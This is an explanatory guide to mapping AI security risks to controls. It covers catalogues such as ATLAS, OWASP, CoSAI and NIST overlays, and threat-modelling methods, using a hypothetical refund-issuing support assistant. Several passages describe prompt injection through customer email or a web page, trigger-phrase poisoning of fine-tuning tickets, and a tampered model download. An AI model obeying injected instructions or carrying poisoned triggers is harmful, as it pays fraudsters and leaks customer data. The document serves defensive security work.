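# Mapping AI risks to security controls across the AI lifecycle

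## What a risk-to-control mapping is

A risk-to-control mapping is a record that links each risk an organisation has found in a system to the security measures that should reduce it. When the system contains AI, the record also states when in the system's life each measure acts, since some measures protect the training data and others only matter once customers are using the product. Security teams kept such records for ordinary software long before they had to secure language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

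In a hypothetical example, a company downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to run. The company then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on 50,000 past support tickets. The finished assistant reads incoming customer email, searches internal records and can issue refunds of up to $200.

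### The basic terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public glossary of security terms. Its entry for *risk* has more than a dozen definitions, including one about forged messages in cryptography, but their common core is fairly simple.

An asset is anything of value to the organisation. NIST's *asset* entry gives examples ranging from hardware to data and reputation, so the company's assets include its refund budget, its customer records and the fine-tuned model. A threat is a way an attacker or an accident could harm an asset, such as a fraudster writing to the assistant to try to get money. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed. Here, the weakness is that the assistant may follow instructions in a customer's e-mail. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses that an accident triggers as well as those that an attacker exploits.

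A risk is a possible harmful event, together with its likelihood and the damage it would do. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits the harm, such as checking every refund request against the customer's order history. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place, and there is nearly always some. For example, a fraudster with a genuine order would pass the order check. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit MITRE for securing systems that contain AI, notes that an organisation must accept residual risk, transfer it, ignore it or manage it by other means such as insurance.

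*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) builds each risk description from four inputs: an asset, a threat to it, a vulnerability that makes the threat possible, and the consequence if the threat succeeds. "E-mail fraud" lacks some of these inputs, so it is not a risk in this sense. A full description would be "A fraudster e-mails instructions to the assistant, which cannot tell them from the company's own, and the company pays a refund it does not owe." The longer version is more useful because each part suggests a different remedy. The company could take away the assistant's refund tool, make the assistant harder to fool, or limit how much it can pay out.

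NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) defines exposure as likelihood multiplied by impact. Considering the two factors separately helps in judging what a control does. The $200 cap in the example limits the damage from each bad refund but not the number of bad refunds, so 500 successful e-mails would cost up to $100,000.

### What the record contains

A risk-to-control mapping is most similar to a risk register, the list of known risks that many organisations already keep. NIST offers a register template with twelve fields, including a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the type and cost of the response, and the owner accountable for the risk. The template has no field for the lifecycle stage or for evidence that the response works. NIST presents it as a starting point and suggests that organisations can add the residual risk after the response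 and keep the fuller history in a separate, linked record.

The two missing fields, stage and evidence, matter a lot for an AI system. A problem can enter at one stage and appear at another. For example, someone alters a support ticket before training, and the company finds out months later from the assistant's replies. Without evidence, an entry reading "input filter" looks the same whether the filter stops nearly every attack or none. One row of the invented company's mapping might look like this.

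| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A fraudster's e-mail contains instructions that the assistant follows, and the company pays a refund it does not owe |
| Stage | Operation |
| Control | The refund tool compares each request with the order record before paying |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Evidence | Log of a test in which staff sent e-mails with planted instructions, with the date and model version |
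| Residual risk | A fraudster with a genuine order can still obtain a refund that company policy does not allow |

Risks and controls usually have many-to-many links. For example, the order check also helps against ordinary mistakes by the assistant, and the refund risk needs more than one control.

A compliance checklist starts with a list of controls rather than risks, and the assessor ticks those that are present. The company could truthfully tick encryption, staff passwords and backups, and its assistant would still pay the fraudster. Kressel and colleagues similarly worry that professional assessors may miss threats specific to AI if they take their criteria from conventional IT systems.

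An ad hoc review relies on the reviewer's own judgement, with no prescribed method or list. A good reviewer may find a weakness that appears on nobody's list, but a manager may struggle to tell afterwards what the reviewer judged acceptable and what never came up. A mapping makes some of this visible, because a risk without a control leaves an empty cell. It can't reveal a risk that nobody wrote down, because a table with a missing row still looks complete. Quinn and colleagues warn that a risk missed at the identification stage is left out of all later analysis. There is little evidence on whether mappings find more than ad hoc reviews in practice.

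### Where the practice comes from

Control catalogues supply one half of a mapping. The best-known is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a long list of security and privacy controls from which US federal agencies select the ones their systems need. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST's announcement of the fifth revision, describes it as written for critical infrastructure as well as for government. In August 2025 NIST issued release 5.2.0, which mainly concerns the security of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI when Kressel and colleagues wrote in April 2025, so they built their framework from the existing controls to fill that gap.

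The practice of giving reasons for including or omitting controls comes from ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An organisation that wants certification must produce a Statement of Applicability, which lists a full set of candidate controls and justifies including or omitting each one. *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, a short guide for organisations seeking certification from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), describes the statement as the main link between the risk assessment, the chosen controls and the state of their implementation. It recommends linking each control to documents showing that it is in place. The statement therefore contains most of a risk-to-control mapping, but its rows are controls and the risks appear as reasons.

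Microsoft engineers started from threats. In an April 1999 memo, *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg proposed that every Microsoft product team look for six classes of threat, with the initials STRIDE, during the design phase. The memo ran in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade, Adam Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*. Each class corresponds to a security property that the attack breaks, and Shostack matched the two in a chart for Microsoft's developers. The last column below applies the classes to the support assistant.

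| Class | Meaning | Property it breaks | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A fraudster writes in another customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Someone edits the support tickets before fine-tuning |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and no log exists |
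| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not see it | Confidentiality | The assistant quotes one customer's record to another |
| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unavailable | Availability | A flood of very long e-mails stalls the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | Authorization | An outsider's e-mail steers the refund tool |

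The classes were useful because each has a set of standard defences, so a developer who has classified a threat should know roughly what to do about it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives this reasoning, but also concedes that the classes overlap a great deal and are not a rigorous classification. Shostack reports that Microsoft staff used to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and that this went much better with some structure. This is a practitioner's impression, with no figures behind it. Kohnfelder and Garg also anticipated the ISO habit in one respect, since they thought a team could often reasonably leave a denial-of-service threat unaddressed if it identified the threat and gave its reasons.

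STRIDE is abstract, and defenders also wanted to know what real attackers do. At MITRE, the red team that attacks in security exercises and the blue team that defends had no shared way to talk about attacks, so one group recorded the behaviour of real adversaries in a spreadsheet. MITRE released it publicly in 2015 as ATT&CK. ATT&CK's current lead tells this history in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense*. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are the ways to achieve them.

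A risk-to-control mapping links attacks to the controls that address them. It is useful because a list of attack techniques doesn't show which controls to buy, and a control catalogue doesn't describe attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at MITRE, produced over 6,300 links between SP 800-53 controls and ATT&CK techniques. According to *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, the aim was to spare organisations the baseline work and let them concentrate on their own environment. They still have to assess that environment, because a published link means only that a control is relevant to a technique in general, and a particular company may have installed it badly.

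The AI version followed in October 2020, when Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations released a matrix of attacks on machine-learning systems (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). The matrix took its present name, ATLAS, with version 2.0 in spring 2021. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK and intends the two to complement each other (MITRE, 2023). Its case studies include an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. ATLAS and ATT&CK now overlap more, because the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS now has monthly releases (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *Secure AI v2 release*, 2026), so any mapping that relies on it can go out of date quickly.

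### Why AI systems strain these tools

A language model learns its behaviour from data, so the company in the example cannot find a line of code that decides refunds, as it could in conventional software. This gives attackers a new target, the training data. Tampering with that data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning. If a fraudster slipped a few hundred fake tickets into the 50,000, each showing an agent granting a refund to a customer who used a certain phrase, the fine-tuned assistant might learn to do the same without any change to its code.

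A model can also leak its training data. Kressel and colleagues reason that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the model now contains that information, because clever questioning may extract it. By that rule, the company has to guard its fine-tuned model, including any copy on a developer's test machine, as carefully as the support tickets.

The same e-mail can also get a correct reply one time and a wrong one the next, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of never seeing it work. A fraudster who sends it 500 times would get five refunds on average.

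Training a large model is so expensive that most organisations take one from somebody else, and Kressel and colleagues think these organisations have little or no means of working out the risks of running it. Developers often describe the training data poorly, and an attacker could alter the model itself as well as the data. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, which MITRE added to ATLAS as a case study, researchers modified a finished language model so that it returned false facts. A company that downloaded such a model would not discover the alteration by checking its own tickets, however carefully.

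The most awkward difference is that a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. A well-written database program keeps the two apart, so a customer can type anything into the name field without the database running it as a command. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's e-mail and the results of any search of internal records as one stretch of text. Developers can label the parts, but the model has only been trained to follow the labels, and it sometimes fails to. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is inside material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page. In another of the 2023 cases that MITRE describes, a malicious website read through a ChatGPT plugin could use indirect injection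 to take control of a chat session and extract the conversation history.

Prompt injection fits more than one STRIDE class. The fraudster's text passes for the company's own, which is spoofing. It lets an outsider use the refund tool, which is elevation of privilege. If the assistant reveals a customer's record, that is information disclosure. Each class has its own defences, so filing the attack under only one would leave out controls that the company needs. Kohnfelder and Garg had listed a similar attack under elevation of privilege, in which untrusted data runs as code inside a trusted process. In 1999 the typical cause was a programming error, which a programmer could correct. But the support assistant has to read what strangers write to be useful, so much of the protection has to come from controls outside the model that limit which records it may search and which refunds it may pay.

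## Choosing catalogues of AI risks and controls

The company with the support assistant doesn't have to write its list of risks and controls from scratch, because non-profits, industry coalitions and governments have published many. The harder job is working out what each one covers. Some catalogues list what attackers do, others list what defenders should do, and a few list both and link them. A mapping needs both attacks and defences, so the company can either start from a catalogue that already has the links or join two catalogues itself, which takes more work than it appears to.

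### Lists of attacks

ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI, is the most detailed of the attack lists discussed here. It catalogues attack techniques, many of which have narrower sub-techniques. Version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 84 techniques under 16 tactics, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI losses insurers cover. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies for the same version. According to the same guide, ATLAS had only 66 techniques a month earlier.

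Those counts are now too low. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a phase of joint work with companies that ended in April 2026. Part of that work concerned agents, which are AI systems that act with little human supervision. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reviews 2026 entries that include poisoning an agent's tools, poisoning its memory, and "clickbait" for agents that browse the web.

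ATLAS is for security teams and has well over a hundred entries, which a small company may find hard to get through. Cunningham and Dotter describe a recently added filter that sorts techniques by maturity. This should help a company short of time, which could start with the mature threats and return to the emerging ones later.

ATLAS also attaches mitigations to its techniques, which loosely links attacks to controls, but the mitigations are very general. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) aims to assess from a project's files how exposed it is to each technique, and the mitigations were too abstract for that. The paper therefore adds a layer of specific controls, each tied to something an assessor can inspect, such as a list of software dependencies or a scan report. A person then had to decide which of those controls counted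 towards which mitigation. A company that uses ATLAS should expect to do the same work.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, writes for developers and keeps its lists short. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers broad kinds of weakness in products built on large language models (LLMs). Prompt injection comes first. Another entry, excessive agency, covers a model with more power than its task needs. The support assistant would have excessive agency if its refund tool had no cap.

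OWASP has three further lists for agents, and they are easy to confuse:

- *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* came out in February 2025 and has 15 threats. *MATRA* (2026), a threat-modelling study of the AI assistant OpenClaw, describes it as an expansion of the LLM list for the particular problems of agents.
- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications carries the year 2026 in its title. It is the shorter list, and a better place for a developer to start.
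- The Agentic Skills Top 10 concerns skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* still classed it as an incubator project in April 2026.

The support assistant is an LLM application, and it is also an agent because it can pay out money. Its developers would therefore need the LLM list and either the first or second agent list. They would find some form of prompt injection on each list.

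### Lists of controls, and lists with both

Attack lists rarely contain controls precise enough for an engineer to implement. NIST's SP 800-53 is the usual source of such controls, but it covers information systems in general. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a catalogue specifically for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. The first version, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and the guidelines for version 1.1 followed in June 2026. Each objective describes a result that an organisation should achieve but doesn't specify most of the engineering needed to achieve it.

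The matrix is for companies that provide or use AI services, often in the cloud. Its columns show who should own each control, such as the model provider or the application provider. They also show which broad threats the control addresses, such as data poisoning or model theft. The support company can use these tags to narrow the 243 rows to a manageable number, but the tags are coarse. For example, a control against fake support tickets and a control against a tampered model download can both have the same "data poisoning" tag.

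*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, covers a narrower problem, the theft of a model from the company that trained it. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The report is meant for companies that train the most advanced models. The support company started from weights that anyone can download, so only its fine-tuned version needs protecting.

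The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), launched in July 2024, offers a list of both AI risks and controls. CoSAI reports that it has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. The list began as a map of AI risks and controls that Google built for its own Secure AI Framework (SAIF), with 15 risks. Google donated the data to the coalition in September 2025, and CoSAI (2025) announced the result as the CoSAI Risk Map, which it promised to keep expanding.

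The Risk Map lists risks and controls and records the links between them. Google's original also marked whether the maker of a model or the business using the model should deal with each risk. CoSAI keeps the map in a public code repository, where anyone can propose a change. According to CoSAI's description of its projects, it also has a group working on a checklist and a scorecard to go with a taxonomy of risks and controls. CoSAI recommends that organisations using the map start from their role and end by building the controls into everyday software development.

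CoSAI's map is probably the most convenient starting point for the support company. The main reservation is that many of CoSAI's members sell AI models or security products, so a company that relied on the map alone would be adopting their view of which risks matter.

### Official guidance in December 2026

Government bodies have been slower, and much of what they have announced is still in draft. NIST's most relevant project will adapt SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue for one kind of system, with changes or extra guidance where the general wording doesn't fit. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of September 29 had told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial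 Intelligence". NIST did not change earlier documents, so readers need to search for both names to find all the project's documents.

The project is well behind its first timetable. NIST aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead published an annotated outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which moved the first drafts to the third fiscal quarter, between April and June. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed that outline as the newest text when NIST updated the page on October 20. The only other document is a concept paper from August 2025. NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

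The outline is still worth reading for its method. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2, published in 2025) and matches the attacks to SP 800-53 controls. It then marks the controls it assumes an organisation already has, those in its standard set for systems where a breach would do moderate damage. Finally, it tailors the selection to particular uses. Each control's entry lists the lifecycle phases where it applies (training, deployment, maintenance or all of them) and the identifier of the attack it addresses. A finished overlay would therefore provide most of a risk-to-control mapping.

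The outline gives 11 example controls and names another 48 as candidates. NIST plans to keep the wording of all 11 controls and add an explanation to each. For vulnerability scanning, it also recommends values for settings that the catalogue leaves to the organisation. For example, least privilege is the rule that people should have only the access their jobs require, and NIST's explanation extends it to models and data pipelines. The examples suggest that NIST sees much of AI security as applying familiar controls to new kinds of components.

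The January outline covers only predictive AI and works through two examples, forecasting when machines will break down and screening job applicants. The support assistant would come under the later volumes on generative AI and on agents. On those topics, NIST has published only the concept paper and short descriptions of each volume's scope. In the meantime, the company could use the matrix in MITRE's SAFE-AI framework, which maps SP 800-53 controls to AI threats.

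NIST's second project, the Cyber AI Profile, applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve. NIST released a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft's three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the framework, the draft discusses all three areas and proposes a priority from 1 to 3.

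Only the profile's first focus area is relevant to a mapping for the support assistant. Its entries describe outcomes, so the company would still need a list of threats and a list of controls. The profile may be more useful to a security manager deciding what to fund first.

NIST planned a fuller public draft of the profile for 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May. The first covered changes to the profile's elements and contents that NIST had proposed after reading the comments. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft.

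ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, came out in October 2026 after four years of work. IsecT's page *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), part of an independent guide to this family of standards, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. The standard spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, how it could harm the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to lifecycle stages and to the assets they affect. The standard therefore covers both threats and controls, though with far fewer entries than ATLAS. It is guidance, so an organisation that wants a certificate still needs ISO 27001.

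IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. The same criticism applies to ATLAS. The support company's assistant, for example, might refund the wrong customer with no attacker involved, and the company would itself have to add a row for that risk.

The British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles that run from secure design to the end of a system's life. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification later that year, and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, around the start of 2026. The code and the standard are so similar that a company following one gains little from mapping the other separately. Both assign separate duties to developers, to the organisations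 that operate a system and to those in charge of its data.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its Guidelines on Securing AI Systems in October 2024. They are also voluntary and follow the lifecycle, and a companion guide has more practical measures. A year later the agency opened a consultation on an addendum for agents. (The agency and the Cloud Security Alliance both go by "CSA", which causes some confusion in reference lists.)

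### What a crosswalk loses

Because there are so many catalogues, most organisations use more than one and link them with a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one catalogue with those of another. A crosswalk saves a lot of work when a customer asks about OWASP and an auditor asks about SP 800-53, but it also loses information.

An entry in one catalogue often has no counterpart in another. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) mapped 333 techniques from ATT&CK to ATLAS, but MITRE's own cross-references covered only 33 of them, about 10%. The study matched the other 300 by tactic, meaning the attacker's general aim, and labels these matches as its own inferences. Such matches are weak because two techniques can share an aim, such as stealing data, and need quite different controls. A company therefore couldn't safely assume that the controls for one technique would work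 for its match. The labels are still good practice because they let readers see which matches come from MITRE.

CoSAI has the same difficulty with its own map. Some of its risks have no matching ATLAS technique, and CoSAI calls its mappings to other frameworks unofficial and partly approximate. A missing match may mean that nobody has recorded an attack of that kind, or only that ATLAS divides the subject differently.

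ATLAS and a specialist taxonomy can classify the same kind of attack differently. *SoK* proposes a classification of prompt injections called PIAtlas and compares it with ATLAS entry by entry. Even the ATLAS entry for prompt injection falls outside PIAtlas, along with its direct, indirect and triggered sub-techniques, because ATLAS divides prompt injection by how the attacker's text reaches the model, and PIAtlas doesn't classify delivery. Neither catalogue is wrong, but a crosswalk that matched their entries by the name "prompt injection" would join two lists that sort the same attacks by different properties.

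Broad categories can hide gaps in coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares ACE, its collection of attacks on agents, with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the LLM list and 15 from the agent threats. ACE has at least one attack in 11 of them and partly covers another three. The paper notes that one attack shows only that a category is represented, since ACE may lack many other attacks of the same kind. Checklists of covered categories tend to omit such caveats.

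These losses add up when a company chains crosswalks together. Suppose the support company starts with the risk of fake support tickets in its training data. One table matches this risk to OWASP's category for data and model poisoning, and a second matches that category to a control that checks the digital signature on a downloaded model. Both matches are reasonable because the category covers tampering with either data or models. But the signature check doesn't protect against fake tickets, so the mapping shows a control for a risk that has none. If 90% of the matches in each table were sound and the errors were independent, only about 81% of the chains through both tables would be sound.

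Published comparisons can help a company choose a catalogue, if the company considers who made them. Cisco, which sells AI security products, released its own Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in 2025 and argues that the existing frameworks each cover only part of the field. That may well be true, since ATLAS and OWASP were never meant to cover everything. But Cisco chose the criteria, and they favour a framework that it designed to be broad. Academic comparisons can have the same problem. Huang and colleagues compare nine approaches, including ATLAS and their own, on eight criteria, such as whether the results trace back to evidence, and only their own meets all eight. A buyer could reasonably trust such comparisons on what rival frameworks leave out, but discount the ratings that the makers give their own frameworks.

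### Which catalogues to pick

The table lists the main candidate catalogues. The last column matters most for a mapping because it shows how much work remains to link risks to controls.

| Catalogue | What it lists | Size | Edition | Links from risks to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attack techniques | 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques in November 2025; more since | Monthly releases | Yes, but to very general mitigations |
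| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Kinds of weakness | 10 | 2025 | Advice under each entry |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Kinds of risk in agents | 10 | 2026 | Advice under each entry |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives | 243 in the first version | Version 1.1 guidelines, June 2026 | Tags for broad threats |
| CoSAI Risk Map | Risks and controls | Began with 15 risks from Google | Continuous updates | Yes |
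| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats with mitigations | At least 12 threats | First edition, October 2026 | Yes |
| NIST overlays | SP 800-53 controls for AI | 11 examples, 48 more candidates | Outline, January 2026 | Planned |

Which catalogues an organisation needs depends largely on its role. A company that trains models has to protect the training data and the weights, so it needs the full range of ATLAS and something like the RAND report. NIST intends one of its overlays for such developers. It would connect SP 800-53 to NIST's existing document on secure development practices for generative AI and its draft on preventing misuse of powerful models, although NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the resources for this as pending.

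A company that builds an application on somebody else's model can do little about how the model was trained, but it controls what the model can read and do, which is mostly what the OWASP lists cover. A customer who buys a finished product controls even less and will find the ownership column of the AI Controls Matrix useful mainly as a list of questions for the supplier.

The support company is an application builder, but because it fine-tunes a model, it also faces a model maker's risk of data poisoning. If it used only the OWASP list for agents, it might overlook that risk in the 50,000 tickets. It should therefore also use the poisoning entries from ATLAS or ISO/IEC 27090.

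The choice of catalogue also depends on the type of system. A model that only predicts when a machine will fail takes no instructions in natural language, so its owner can skip most of OWASP's material on LLMs. The older attacks in ISO/IEC 27090 are more relevant to such a model. One example is evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that causes the model to make a wrong prediction.

For systems built on language models, a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison helps decide whether the agent lists are worth using. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites it as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The combination is dangerous because an attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the system find private data and send it out. The support assistant meets all three conditions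 because it searches customer records, reads e-mail from strangers and writes back to them.

After that, it is sensible to prefer a catalogue that links risks directly to controls, and to add a second one only for a gap the company can name. The CoSAI Risk Map with the OWASP agent list would be a reasonable start here. A supplier to the US government would more likely begin with SP 800-53 because its customers already use it, even though adding the AI threats would take extra work.

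Whichever catalogues a company chooses, each row of its mapping should include the catalogue, release and identifier of the entry it came from. Huang and colleagues use a single ATLAS release for each assessment and store it with their hand-made links to controls, so that when they repeat the assessment, they know any difference in the results comes from the system. ATLAS changes every month, so a company that doesn't record the release may be unable to tell whether a new gap in its mapping appeared because somebody removed a control or because MITRE added a technique.

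## Finding the risks at each stage of the lifecycle

A catalogue lists what can go wrong in AI systems generally, and the support company needs to know what can go wrong in its own. Threat modelling means working from a description of a system to a list of the threats it faces. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the assets.
2. Draw how data moves between the parts of the system.
3. Mark the places where trust changes.
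4. Go through a list of threats at each part of the drawing.
5. Write up each plausible threat as a risk and assign it to lifecycle stages.

Most of this process is the same as for ordinary software. For AI, the diagram also has to show how the model was made, and the last step often needs more than one response per risk.

### Drawing the system

The support company already knows its main assets, so it can move on to drawing the system. Security engineers normally use a data-flow diagram for this. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for modelling threats to applications built on language models, notes that these diagrams come in many styles but share four kinds of element. For the assistant, the elements might look like this.

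| Kind of element | In the support assistant |
|---|---|
| External entities | Customers; the developer of the open-weight model |
| Processes | Cleaning the tickets; fine-tuning; testing; the running assistant; the refund tool |
| Data stores | Ticket archive; storage for model weights; customer records; logs |
| Data flows | E-mails, tickets, downloaded weights, search results, refund requests |

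Cleaning, fine-tuning and testing happen before the first customer writes to the assistant. A diagram of only the live product would omit these stages, leaving no place to show a fake ticket.

A trust boundary is a line that data crosses when it passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. The obvious boundary here is where a customer's e-mail reaches the assistant. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) asked Microsoft's engineers to extend the idea to training data by including the data stores and their host systems in the review, and by assuming that an attacker has compromised both the data and its provider. One of the review questions is whether the model trains on input from users. The support company's model does. Although the archive is on the company's own servers, customers wrote part of every ticket in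 it.

Another boundary lies between the assistant and the refund tool. The company owns both, but the tool shouldn't trust a refund request from the assistant, because it may result from something a stranger wrote. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for generative AI, has analysts tag "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on their diagrams. The term fits here because the assistant will usually, but not always, ignore a fraudster's instructions.

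### Going through the threats

The table has 11 elements apart from the data flows. Asking about each of the six STRIDE classes at each element gives 66 questions, and the flows add more. Many have quick answers, but someone has to ask them all. Some classes also need broader definitions than they had in 1999. In *STRIDE-AI*, tampering includes contaminating the training data so that its statistics change, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its rules. Analysts then draw attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks on AI agents and uses AI models to find threats directly from a system diagram.

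Analysts use STRIDE to identify what an attacker could do. Failure mode and effects analysis, which came from military engineering, covers how each asset could fail at its job, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Analysts write down what the asset is for, how it could fail and what would follow. They then match each failure to the security property it breaks, which determines its STRIDE class.

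The ticket archive, for example, should contain true records of how staff handled real requests. It could fail to do so because a fraudster invented some of the requests, or because a faulty export dropped every ticket in which staff refused a refund, so that the model learned from examples in which customers always got their money. The second failure involves no attack, so a list of attacks would probably not have prompted anyone to look for it. The drawback of this approach is the labour it takes. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* that an earlier version needed manual mapping, and that the earlier version's evaluation covered one use case without any users.

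Analysts must also choose whether to begin with attacks or assets. An analyst who begins with attacks takes one from ATLAS and checks, step by step, whether it would work on the product. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel argue for beginning with assets. The analyst examines each vulnerability in the product, records what it would let an attacker do to the AI assets, and can then reuse that record for many attacks. The researchers object that starting from attacks means re-analysing the product for each new attack. It also requires access to information about every part of the pipeline, which they say companies that buy in models and data rarely have. The first objection is serious because ATLAS is growing quickly, but it concerns effort, and a method that saves effort could still miss risks.

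Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish eight types of AI asset, including validation results, which are easy to overlook. An attacker can use these records of how a model performed in tests to find its weaknesses. If the support company keeps a log of every trick that got past its assistant, that log belongs on the asset list because it would be very useful to a fraudster.

They also define nine capabilities an attacker can have over an asset, such as reading part of it or contributing to it, to replace the vague idea that the attacker "controls" it. Full control of a component usually gives weaker control of the whole. A fraudster chooses every word of an e-mail, but the model's input also includes the company's instructions and any search results. The fraudster can add to that input but can't read or rewrite the rest of it. Similarly, someone who can change the training data can influence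 the model but can't set its weights directly. These distinctions later help the company decide what a control must prevent.

### Software that suggests the threats

ThreatFinderAI, a tool by von der Assen and colleagues, automates much of the search for threats. The user names the asset and the security property that matter most, then draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. Each symbol has a machine-readable label, so the software can extract the assets from the drawing and look them up in an attack graph. The graph links threats to asset types and lifecycle stages, and draws on ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user discards threats that don't apply. The tool then suggests controls and can estimate the remaining losses.

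The choice of filters strongly affects which threats the tool shows. A law firm used the tool to plan a system in which a hosted language model would draft objection letters. The tool found ten assets, and four remained after the firm chose confidentiality as its goal. It suggested six threats to those four assets, and the planners filtered out the threats from the development stages, which left three. This was reasonable because the firm would not train a model on its customers' data. The support company does train on customer data, so the same filter would hide the threat of poisoned tickets.

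Jedrzejewski and colleagues go further and propose that a language model write the threat model. Their system would retrieve design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, and give them to the model with the analyst's request. Analysts would apply ATLAS, the OWASP list or STRIDE to the diagram, and the system would produce a new threat model whenever the application gained a component. These updates would be valuable, since few teams redo a threat model as often as they change their software.

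The output is hard to check. Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan automatic tests and a "health score" for each threat model, but concede that there is no agreed benchmark for a good threat model. When they wrote the paper, they had tried only a simple example with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very weak by current standards. A stronger model would surely write a better list, but the company would still need someone who knew the system to notice what was missing.

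### Placing a risk in the lifecycle

Once the company has a list of risks, it has to decide which stage each one belongs to. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, on which the CoSAI Risk Map is based, identifies where each risk enters the system, where it shows, and where an organisation can reduce it.

Data can be poisoned before the company collects it, while the company processes it or trains on it, or while it is in storage. The poisoning may become apparent during data filtering or evaluation, or only when the finished model misbehaves. The company can reduce the risk mainly in the early stages, by cleaning the data, restricting access and checking integrity.

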